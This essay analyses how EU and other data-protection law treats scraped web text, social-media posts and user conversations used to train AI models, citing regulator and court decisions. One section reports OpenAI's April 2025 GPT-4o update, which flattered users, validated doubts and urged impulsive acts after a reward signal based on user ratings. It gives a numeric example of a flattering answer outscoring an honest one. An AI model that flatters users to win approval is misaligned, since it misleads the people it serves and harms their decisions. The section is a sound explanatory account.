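A developer that scrapes special category data needs an exception under Article 9 as well as passing the balancing test. No crawler can avoid such data entirely. People mention their health, religion and politics on websites about gardening and football, and a developer often can't tell that a page contains such details until it has collected the page. A strict reading of Article 9 would make almost any large scraped corpus unlawful.

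Search engines also link to pages that contain sensitive data. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice refused to exempt them from the prohibition on processing such data, but held that it applies to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to assess sensitive data when a person asks it to remove a link that appears in a search for their name, but it does not have to check every page before indexing it.

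The EDPB thinks this reasoning "can be relevant" to scraping for AI if four conditions are met:

- the processing is relevantly similar to what a search engine does
- the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, and not on purpose
- it is difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data the processing includes
- the developer takes measures within its powers to prevent the data from spreading

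A developer must filter out sensitive data and exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of it. It must delete any such data it finds later, including data that a person plausibly points out. The developer must then train and test the model so that it doesn't reveal such data, filter the model's outputs, and keep monitoring them after release. The EDPB also wants developers to consider "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) as the technology improves.

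The analogy is strained because a search engine links to a page on someone else's website and can remove the link the same day, whereas a developer changes the model's parameters and can't easily change them back, as the EDPB acknowledges. A search engine also exists to direct people to particular pages, while a language model's developer would prefer that the model not reproduce them. The EDPB leaves each developer to show that training meets the similarity condition. But it asks for much more than the Court did, since the search engine could wait for a complaint and the developer has to act before, during and after training. This compromise is workable, but a court might not accept it.

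These measures come closer than anything else in the draft to regulating a model's disposition, because a developer who trains and tests a model not to reveal people's illnesses makes it more discreet. But the law covers only discretion about the people in the training data and leaves the rest of the model's character to the developer.

### The teacher's post

Scraping the teacher's post passes the first step, because selling a general-purpose chatbot is a legitimate interest. At the second step, the developer can say that it needs examples of how people write about depression, but it will struggle to show that it needs her pseudonym and town.

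The balance is close if the forum neither blocks crawlers nor mentions AI. The developer can point out that the page is open and that she posted on it herself. But the post is about her mental health, she is a private person who has never dealt with the developer, and she could lose her job if a model helps someone identify her. People who post on a support forum also expect replies from other members. The developer should lose if it did nothing to protect her. If it removed her identifying details and took the precautions in Example 7, it would have a reasonable argument, though a much weaker one if the forum had told its members that it bans AI scraping.

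The EDPB gives an example in which a developer collects posts going back 20 years from forums and social media, without direct identifiers. The developer can publish a notice instead of contacting each author, which would take disproportionate effort, so an author would probably never find out that her posts were collected. In a contrasting example, a developer fine-tunes a model on the discussions of a closed group of 5,000 named people. It has their email addresses, so it must inform them individually.

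Even if the balance favors the developer, Article 9 still applies. It has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and the developer could argue that she did this with her own illness. That is debatable, because she used a pseudonym and was hiding the illness from her school, and the exception doesn't cover what members wrote about their husbands and mothers. *GC and Others* is unlikely to help either. A forum about depression contains health data by design, so nobody who chose to scrape it could call the collection incidental. The safest course is to leave out the whole forum.

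If she had written the same words in a thread about tomatoes, the developer could have collected them by accident and kept them until it identified them as health data. The draft therefore focuses on excluding places where people discuss illness at length, and allows for the accidental collection of stray remarks elsewhere.

### Criticism of the draft

EPIC, an American privacy organization, told the EDPB in October 2026 that the draft should state when developers cannot legally train on scraped data, which EPIC believes is nearly always. It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for other purposes and later sell to AI companies. Advice on what to do before scraping will have little effect if it doesn't cover the companies that scrape.

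The GDPR applies to data brokers whether or not the draft guidelines discuss them, and the draft does cover a developer that obtains a dataset someone else has scraped. That developer needs its own legal basis and can filter the dataset before training. But it can't prevent the original collection, and it may not know which websites had opposed the scraping.

Whether EPIC is right that lawful scraping is so rare depends on how regulators read the draft. If they treat Example 7 as the standard, very few existing corpora would meet it, and EPIC would be more or less right. If they treat it as one easy case among many, a careful developer could argue that other scraping is lawful too. The EDPB has left this open, which makes it easier to get agreement from national authorities with different views.

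A developer could make nearly the opposite complaint, because the assessment depends on the expectations of millions of strangers and has no numerical thresholds. A company learns that it got the balance wrong only when an authority disagrees, possibly years after training. Some of the advice is also hard to follow at scale. To delete health data, a developer has to run software over every page to find it, and the software will miss some health data and flag some text that isn't health data.

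The uncertainty is a fair objection, and a few more examples between the extremes would reduce it. The difficulty of filtering is a weaker reason to relax the rules, because developers already filter web text for quality and duplicates, and excluding a list of websites is easier than either. The EDPB also asks only for measures in line with the state of the art, so the filter need not be perfect.

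### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union may soon change the rules the draft is based on. In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal was controversial among member states' governments from the start. But the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, announced a common position on the package (document ST 14756/2026) on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its version of the article is numbered 88bis.

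| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Names legitimate interests expressly | Also names legitimate interests expressly |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Special category data in training sets | New exception for data that remain despite precautions | Exception for incidental, residual data only |
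| Pseudonymized data | Outside the GDPR in some circumstances, through a narrower definition of personal data | Definition unchanged, but a new Article 25a covers recipients who cannot identify anyone |

Under Article 21, people who use their right to object have to give reasons related to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's version would have let the teacher object without giving a reason.

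The Council would replace the search engine analogy for special category data with a written rule. According to KIberblick, companies could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is close to what the EDPB already asks for, but developers would no longer need to argue that training resembles web search. Collecting health data by scraping a support forum for people with depression would still not count as incidental.

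Article 25a could matter more for purpose limitation than the article on AI. Pseudonymized data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, so purpose limitation would not apply to that recipient's use. A developer that bought a pseudonymized archive of messages might then be free to train on it for any purpose. The rule would be less useful to developers who scrape the open web, because anyone can paste a sentence from the teacher's post into a search engine and find the original, with her username and her other posts.

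### Whether purpose limitation would still apply

The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI*, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interests prevail, and that companies could use decades of chats and social media posts almost without limit, as long as the use was in the context of AI. The group also calls the safeguards empty because they refer to provisions that apply anyway.

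KIberblick instead reads the new article as keeping the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f), because the article refers to that provision. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl's (2026) report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, likewise describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis. This reading seems better, because a legislature that wanted training to be lawful in every case could have made AI training a seventh legal basis without mentioning legitimate interests.

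noyb is mostly right about the safeguards where scraping is concerned, since people can already object to processing based on legitimate interests. For training based on some other legal basis, such as a contract, the Council's reference to Article 21 would add something.

Purpose limitation should also remain in force, because it applies whatever the legal basis. Article 88bis would give a social network a legal basis for training on messages from 2010, but the network would still have to show that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the messages. noyb's claim that the big platforms could use everything they hold is therefore too strong. But its concern is reasonable, because a regulator may hesitate to call a use incompatible after the legislature has singled it out as legitimate. A sentence in the new article stating that Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) still apply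 would remove the doubt.

The article would change less for scrapers than either side suggests. It would settle the first step of the assessment, which developers already pass easily. Necessity, expectations and exclusions would still matter, though companies would argue for applying all three less strictly. Spain seems to have feared this. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), it wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymize it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out a particular technology.

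### The supporters' case, and where Parliament stands

Supporters want legal certainty. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests to train models, but their right to do so has been disputed. EAIF (2026), in industry feedback on the proposal, describes Article 88c as a clarification. Some in the industry think the package does too little. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology trade association, welcomes the package but calls it "largely an administrative clean-up" that leaves most of the decisive rules intact.

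The debate is also about competition. Aura Salla, a center-right member of the European Parliament, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. noyb replies that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones, and that the American companies would gain the most. How well each argument applies depends on the data. A platform with twenty years of private messages has an advantage that no start-up can match, and a looser rule would increase it. The open web is available to everyone, so a clear rule on scraping could help a small company that can't afford years of litigation.

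Not all businesses support the change. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, of whom 64% opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without consent. They are a small group from one industry, and their job is to look for regulatory risks, but the change is meant to simplify their work.

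Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision, which may be compatible with that vote. Stroebele Romero reports that Germany had pushed harder than any other country for further changes to the GDPR, including exemptions for some businesses. According to KIberblick, Germany's main complaint about the final text was weak protection of trade secrets. Germany was therefore probably not voting for stricter limits on training.

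Parliament has not adopted a position and expects to do so in February 2027. Only then can it begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. Salla leads the work with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat who says she will accept no compromises on data protection. A draft report by two committees in June largely preserved existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

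## What regulators and courts have decided about scraped and posted data

Regulators have issued much guidance on training data but few decisions. Most concern Clearview AI, OpenAI or Meta, and some of the best-known rulings were only about which authority had the power to act. The decisions are still worth examining one at a time because they show what companies had to change in their data.

### Clearview AI

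Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces. Its crawler copies photographs of faces from public web pages, and by early 2021 it had collected more than three billion. Software converts each face into 512 numbers. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software converts that too, looks for similar sets of numbers, and returns the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Companies and regulators often cite Clearview's case in arguments about scraping, although it uses the photographs to look people up, not to train a language model.

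The *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, found that Clearview had needed consent for the photographs it scraped and never sought it. People had posted them to keep up with friends or to network professionally. Clearview replied that the photographs were "publicly available". The federal, Alberta and British Columbia exceptions for public information cover only listed kinds of sources, and the regulators refused to count social media among them. People can edit or delete what they post there, unlike what appears in a book or newspaper, and often someone other than the person pictured had posted the photograph.

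The regulators also found Clearview's purpose inappropriate, and consent could not have made it appropriate. They gave three reasons: the purpose was unrelated to why people had posted the photographs, it often worked against those people, and it put them at risk of significant harm although most would never be involved in a crime. The first reason is very close to purpose limitation. Clearview fairly objected that a legitimate purpose doesn't become illegitimate just because it differs from the original one, and the regulators did not answer this separately. They relied on the three reasons together, so their finding doesn't establish that an unrelated purpose is inappropriate for that reason alone.

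Clearview's crawler obeyed robots.txt and avoided photographs behind privacy settings, but neither precaution saved it.

The regulators recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting Canadians' images and delete the ones it had. The company had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it did not commit to the other two steps. It offered only to try to limit its collection of images it could identify as Canadian, and only if the regulators suspended their investigation. In December 2021, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta made the recommendations binding, as the federal office announced in *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021).

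Clearview challenged the orders in court. An Alberta judge struck out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers in the province's exception for public information. British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the regulator's jurisdiction. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), an appeal in the Alberta case and a request to take the British Columbia case to the Supreme Court were pending in May 2026, more than five years after the original finding.

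In 2022, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy. The Garante found that Clearview had no valid legal basis and had breached purpose limitation by using photographs for purposes other than those for which people had put them online. The second finding relies on the stricter reading of purpose limitation, under which the original purpose limits what even a stranger who scrapes the data may do with it. But the database would have been unlawful without that reading, because the lack of a legal basis was enough.

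The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024. It found that the company had no legal basis for its database, had processed biometric data unlawfully and had not told people what it was doing. It ordered Clearview to stop and threatened further penalties of up to about €5 million if it didn't. According to the regulator, Clearview could no longer appeal because it had not objected in time. Clearview said that it has no business in the EU and isn't subject to the GDPR, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country.

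In the United Kingdom, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a lower tribunal decided in 2023 that it lacked the power to do so. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Its ruling confirms that a foreign scraper can fall under UK law, but it did not decide whether Clearview broke that law. The lower tribunal must now hear Clearview's arguments about the scraping itself, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. However, Clearview received permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

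### Italy and OpenAI

The Garante began investigating OpenAI after a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The investigation soon extended to the training data. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the pretraining text came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. The rest was licensed or produced in-house. People had published the public pages for many different reasons.

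On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Twelve days later, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, set out in the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to publish a notice about training that also covered people who had never used ChatGPT, and give them a way to object. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests. It also had to run a media campaign telling Italians that it had probably collected their data. None of the conditions required it to remove a category of web pages.

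In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that the company had failed to report the data breach, be sufficiently transparent, verify users' ages or properly carry out the earlier campaign. It also found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal basis before it began using the training data. OpenAI answered that the GDPR had not applied to it until it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. Its lawyers began documenting its legitimate interests in January 2023.

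A dated assessment written before the scraping began would have answered this complaint without any change to the corpus, though a regulator could still have disagreed with the assessment.

On 18 March 2026, a judge in Rome annulled the decision without considering any of this. Under the GDPR, a company established in the EU normally answers to one lead authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognized as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations already complete by then, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the whole case should have moved, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to examine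 the violations to determine which authority had jurisdiction.

The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other objections, including the one about its legal basis, so the substance of the Garante's decision remains open, although the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning it. Training on scraped pages without a documented legal basis may still be unlawful in Italy.

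The case changed the corpus very little. It led mainly to notices and objection forms, so any removals would have happened one request at a time. From August 2023, website owners could also block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but by then OpenAI had collected most of the public text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Meta's public posts

Meta wanted to train its models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, this included profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups. People had posted this material to talk to friends, join in groups or sell things. Meta also planned to use people's exchanges with its AI.

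Purpose limitation should matter more here than in the scraping cases, because Meta collected the posts itself to run social networks. At least for old posts, the new use has to pass the compatibility test.

Meta paused its AI training plan in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead authority in the EU, and spent about a year in talks with the Commission and other authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta developed safeguards such as a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. It then announced that training would begin on 27 May 2025. The Commission took no formal action against the revised plan and said it would monitor the training.

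The Data Protection Commission prefers to supervise AI through voluntary engagement. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this engagement as separate from formal inquiries and as a way to influence a product before any processing begins. A change made before training is more useful than a fine afterwards, because training is hard to undo. But this approach produces no ruling that others can cite or challenge, so it is hard to know whether the Commission considered training compatible with the purpose of a social network, or why.

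On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request by Verbraucherzentrale NRW to stop Meta's planned AI training on users' posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training needs large amounts of data, and that nobody could reliably anonymize all of it. On balance, it found that Meta's interest prevailed. Meta would use only public posts that search engines could find, had announced its plan in 2024, and would leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could object or make their posts private.

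The court knew that the posts would include sensitive data, some of it about people other than the author. It applied the reasoning about search engines from *GC and Others*, so Meta would have to act on such data only when the person concerned asked. This standard is more lenient than the one in the EDPB's later draft on scraping.

The ruling on the urgent application is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). It followed a provisional review, so a full trial could still reach a different result. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), thinks the court's reasons matter to any company that wants to train on its customers' data.

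Sources conflict on the Hamburg regulator's position. Shortly before the training began, Taylor Wessing cited press reports that the regulator had opened urgent proceedings and wanted to keep Meta from using Germans' data for at least three months. But Facultas (2025), an Austrian legal publisher, reports that the regulator told the court at a hearing on 22 May that it had no legal objection. The regulator did not stop the training.

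Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, was stricter at first. In July 2024, it suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' posts for AI training and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais if Meta disobeyed. It doubted that legitimate interests was a suitable legal basis, found that Meta had told people too little and made objecting too difficult, and worried about children's data. It also noted that people generally post to stay in touch with friends, their community or businesses they like, and would not expect Meta to train AI on years of those posts. Article 7 of Brazil's data protection law encourages this kind of reasoning.

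The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August 2024, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection forms, offer a form to people without accounts, and exclude minors' accounts for the time being. These changes didn't bring the training any closer to what people had in mind when they posted. The ANPD evidently didn't think its concern about the original purpose required a ban once people could find out about the training and refuse.

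In both Europe and Brazil, the training data therefore consisted of adults' public posts, excluding those of people who objected. How much the data changed depends on how many people objected. People mentioned in someone else's comment have less protection, because the notice goes to the comment's author.

### X and Grok

The social network X, formerly Twitter, used its users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. People had written those posts to argue, joke and share news. In August 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using the posts of people in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. The Commission was concerned that X had begun using the posts before giving people a proper way to object.

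X agreed within days to suspend its use of the posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the Commission ended the court case before the High Court had ruled on whether the training was lawful. In April 2025, the Commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, covering X's legal basis and transparency.

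The undertaking removed a specific set of posts from Grok's training data, which few other actions have done. But the set covered about three months of posts from one region, and the remaining posts were presumably similar in tone. Removing it is therefore unlikely to have changed Grok's dispositions noticeably.

### Canada's finding on OpenAI

In May 2026, the four Canadian regulators that had ruled against Clearview published the most detailed of these decisions about a language model. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the joint investigation began in 2023. The training data was trillions of words, mostly from the public web, including social media, product reviews and forum discussions. OpenAI had removed content such as hate speech, pornography and spam, and for GPT-4 it also removed websites that compile information about individuals. It had not screened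 out social media or websites for children. The regulators had to rely largely on OpenAI's account because the company refused to let them examine its systems.

The regulators accepted that building a chatbot was an appropriate purpose, unlike Clearview's. OpenAI argued that its models need informal, spontaneous exchanges to learn how people talk. This argument concerns behavior as well as grammar, because a model trained only on edited text would presumably talk differently. The regulators agreed that varied text could help, but found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data with too few safeguards.

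To show that OpenAI could have done better, they pointed to a filter it developed later that hides private individuals' identifying details before training. This reasoning is weak because a company's ability to do something by 2025 doesn't prove that it could have done it several years earlier at a similar cost. The finding of overcollection is sounder, since OpenAI would not have needed a new invention to leave out websites aimed at children.

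The regulators also found that OpenAI had no valid consent. OpenAI had claimed implicit consent, citing the Alberta ruling on Clearview, in which the judge said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators replied that people were familiar with search engines, but hardly anyone knew about ChatGPT when OpenAI collected the data. Some of the posts were decades old. The regulators saw "no obvious connection" between posting for a specific purpose, such as joining a forum discussion, and having a company use the post to train AI. By their reasoning, the teacher who wrote about her depression on a support forum did not agree to the use of her post for training by making it public.

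The regulators disagreed about what should happen next. The federal office decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models. It reasoned that the new filter reduces the risk to private individuals, that OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal private information, and that many more people now know how companies train AI. It considered the complaint conditionally resolved.

The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta found that their own laws did not allow this. In British Columbia, for example, consent is implicit only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information for that purpose. The other ways to establish consent, such as direct notice with a chance to decline, did not apply either. Both regulators considered the complaint unresolved, though they declined to rule on future models. The Office of the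 Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* notes that Quebec's regulator also left the question of consent unresolved. That regulator had rejected OpenAI's argument that a general exemption for journalistic, historical and genealogical material covered its training data, but accepted that some licensed news might qualify.

The federal position is more practical, but it substitutes public awareness for asking people, so it is open to the same objection as the claim that norms about scraping have changed. The federal office recognized that the data would still include old posts and posts about people other than the writer, and accepted them as probably a small part of it. British Columbia's rule does not treat awareness as consent, but taken literally it would prevent almost any developer from relying on implicit consent for scraped text, since people don't post on forums to supply developers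 with data.

OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and told the regulators that it had used the new filter throughout the training of its current models. The filter hides private people's names and phone numbers but keeps information of public interest about public figures. In OpenAI's tests, it found 98% to 99% of the personal details in a public benchmark. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the filter on a small part of that benchmark, and the benchmark is synthetic text, so the filter may miss more on real web pages. It can remove the details that link an opinion or illness to a person, but it is not designed to remove the opinion itself, so a post's wording and attitude can stay in the corpus.

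South Korea's regulator had asked for a similar but narrower change in March 2024. After reviewing several major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Meta, it found that developers were not doing enough to keep resident registration numbers and payment card numbers out of the public web data they trained on, and it recommended that they remove these numbers more thoroughly. Removing them protects people from fraud but does not affect how a model learns to treat people.

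### Why Clearview lost and Meta won

Clearview and Meta could both use the same photograph from an open Facebook page. The person who posted it didn't do so to help the police identify strangers or to train a chatbot. The new purpose differs from the original one to a similar degree in both cases, so that difference can't explain why regulators condemned Clearview while the Cologne court let Meta proceed.

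The main difference is whether the company is trying to identify people. Clearview keeps faces for that purpose, and its product works only if it can identify them. Meta wants to train its models on the material in bulk and told the court that it would remove direct identifiers. The Canadian regulators drew much the same distinction. They found that Clearview's purpose was inappropriate and OpenAI's was appropriate, although both companies had scraped material that people posted for unrelated reasons.

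Meta also announced its plan, notified its users and let them refuse, and the court gave this considerable weight. Clearview had no relationship with the people in its database. Companies that train on their own users' posts therefore have an advantage over companies that scrape, even though they should find the compatibility test harder to pass. In practice, Meta's users were protected by being able to refuse rather than by the limit on changing the purpose.

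Differences between the laws only partly explain the different outcomes. Canadian law starts from consent, whereas the GDPR also allows companies to rely on legitimate interests, so the Cologne court could accept a legal basis that the Canadian regulators could not. But the Dutch and Italian regulators applied the GDPR to Clearview and still found its database unlawful. The difference in law matters more when comparing the Cologne decision on Meta with the Canadian decision on OpenAI, where a lawful purpose and fairly similar safeguards were not enough for British Columbia and Alberta. The data also differed, since OpenAI had scraped much of the web and Meta was using data from its own platforms.

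The Cologne court also ruled in urgent proceedings, eleven days after the application, whereas the Canadian investigation of Clearview took about a year. In a full trial, judges might look more closely at posts from before 2024, whose authors had no warning, and at people who appear in posts but have no account through which to object. They would probably still distinguish training from facial recognition.

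### What decided the cases

| Case | Main grounds | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Canada | No consent, inappropriate purpose | Orders to stop and delete, still in litigation in May 2026 |
| Clearview, Italy | No legal basis, transparency, purpose limitation | Order to delete |
| Clearview, Netherlands | No legal basis, biometric data, transparency | Order to stop |
| Clearview, UK | Jurisdiction so far | None settled |
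| OpenAI, Italy | No proven legal basis, transparency; annulled over competence | Notices and objection forms |
| Meta, Ireland | No formal decision | A year's delay and new safeguards |
| Meta, Germany | Legitimate interests accepted | Training allowed, without objectors' posts |
| Meta, Brazil | Legal basis, transparency, obstacles to objecting | Two-month suspension, then no posts from minors' accounts |
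| X, Ireland | Undertaking without a ruling | About three months of Europeans' posts excluded |
| AI services, South Korea | Weak removal of identifiers | Recommendation to remove identity and card numbers |
| OpenAI, Canada | Overcollection, no valid consent, transparency | Private people's identifying details hidden |

Purpose limitation was a stated ground in only one of these eleven cases, Italy's action against Clearview, where the lack of a legal basis would have been enough. The same idea influenced three other cases but did not decide any of them on its own. In Canada, the unrelated purpose counted against Clearview and helped defeat OpenAI's claim of implied consent. In Brazil, it led the ANPD to doubt that users expected AI training.

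Legal basis or consent was a main ground in seven of the cases, and in five of those the regulator also found fault with transparency. The right to object did not decide any case by itself, but it often affected the outcome. Italy made offering that right a condition for lifting its 2023 order, Brazil required Meta to make objecting easier before letting it resume, and in Cologne the option to refuse helped Meta win.

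Regulators considered a model's learned behavior in only two of the cases. In 2023, the Garante worried that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that its answers might be unsuitable for children. It required OpenAI to provide correction tools and an age check, but not to train a model with different values. OpenAI had told the Garante that the later stage of training aligns a model with human values and preferences, but none of the violations in the final decision concerned which values those were.

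Canada's federal regulator went further, counting a model's trained refusal to reveal private information as one reason to accept implied consent, so this behavior helped make the use of the data lawful. Quebec's regulator also accepted that a model may need to see personal information in training to learn when to refuse requests for it. On that view, a developer has a reason to keep some personal data in the corpus to make the model more discreet.

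## Conversations, ratings and private messages used in fine-tuning

A developer that scrapes the web gets far more text that way than from its own users, but users' conversations are better suited to fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves. Purpose limitation also applies more clearly to these conversations than to scraped text, because the company collected them itself, under its own terms, and told users what it would do with them. It can't argue, as a scraper can, that it is collecting the data afresh for its own purpose. If it wants to use the conversations for a purpose other than the one it stated, the new purpose has to pass the compatibility test.

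### From a thumbs up to a changed model

The man in the earlier example asked a chatbot to help him refuse his brother a loan, and gave the draft a thumbs up. The company stores the rating with the conversation, because a rating is useless without the answer it refers to. It may then remove names and account numbers. The result is a training example with a prompt (his request and whatever came before it), an answer (the draft) and a label (1 for a thumbs up, 0 for a thumbs down).

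The company could train the model directly to imitate the draft, or it could use millions of such examples to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score s. A standard choice is to treat 1/(1 + e^−s) as the probability of a thumbs up, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Training on the man's click slightly raises the scores of this draft and similar answers. Eventually the reward model can predict how people would rate answers nobody has seen.

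OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step, reinforcement learning. The company gives the language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Anthropic also says it uses people's feedback and ratings, among other things, to make its models helpful and safe.

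The man's own words may have no effect on how the model writes. The model learns from his judgment, averaged with everyone else's.

How much users' ratings affect the model depends on the weight the company gives them. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan. With made-up numbers, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer totals 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The honest answer scores higher if w is below 0.375. Above that, training makes the model more flattering, even though users' ratings haven't changed.

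### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

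The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

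The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to test it, and was misled both times.

This is the clearest public case of users' data changing the character of a widely used model. How much of the change came from ratings is unknown, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time and gave no breakdown. But OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of its own feedback button, and its explanation fits how reward signals work.

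Purpose limitation would have done little to prevent the sycophancy. People who rate an answer expect the company to use the rating to improve its chatbot, and OpenAI did so, which means the old and new purposes were very closely linked. Requiring OpenAI to state its intended values would not have helped either, because its published principles for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI responded with better tests and a promise to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

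### A change of terms at Anthropic

The rule has more effect when a company changes how it uses conversations. Anthropic told users in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* that it would not train its models on their conversations except in certain cases, such as when it had flagged a conversation for safety review. The same policy listed improving its products among the company's legitimate interests. A user could fairly conclude that "improving" did not include training, since the policy dealt with training separately.

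On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train on the conversations of consumers who allowed it. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

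Anthropic described the change to its Claude terms as giving users a choice about training on their chats. The law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described it as training by default unless users refused. Both descriptions are accurate. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on.

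The change applied only to new or resumed chats. For a new chat, training is a stated purpose from the start, so there is no change of purpose to test. Old chats that users don't reopen stay out of training, which avoids the problem Meta had with years of old posts.

Resumed chats are a harder case because, as Anthropic explained in an October 2025 help page, the data it may use includes the entire related conversation. Suppose the man began his chat under the earlier policy and came back months later to ask how to handle his brother's reply. His original messages, written when Anthropic was promising not to train on them, would apparently become training data too. Training on them would be a change of purpose, and the earlier promise counts heavily against compatibility because it shaped what he could expect. Anthropic announced that resumed chats were included, but this helps only if he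 knew about it when he reopened the chat. Anthropic could avoid the problem by using only messages written after the policy changed.

### Opt-out and consent

Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, and its preamble says a pre-ticked box is not enough. A switch that is on by default is much like a pre-ticked box. If European users saw the design that ICAI describes, those who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch probably did not legally consent to training.

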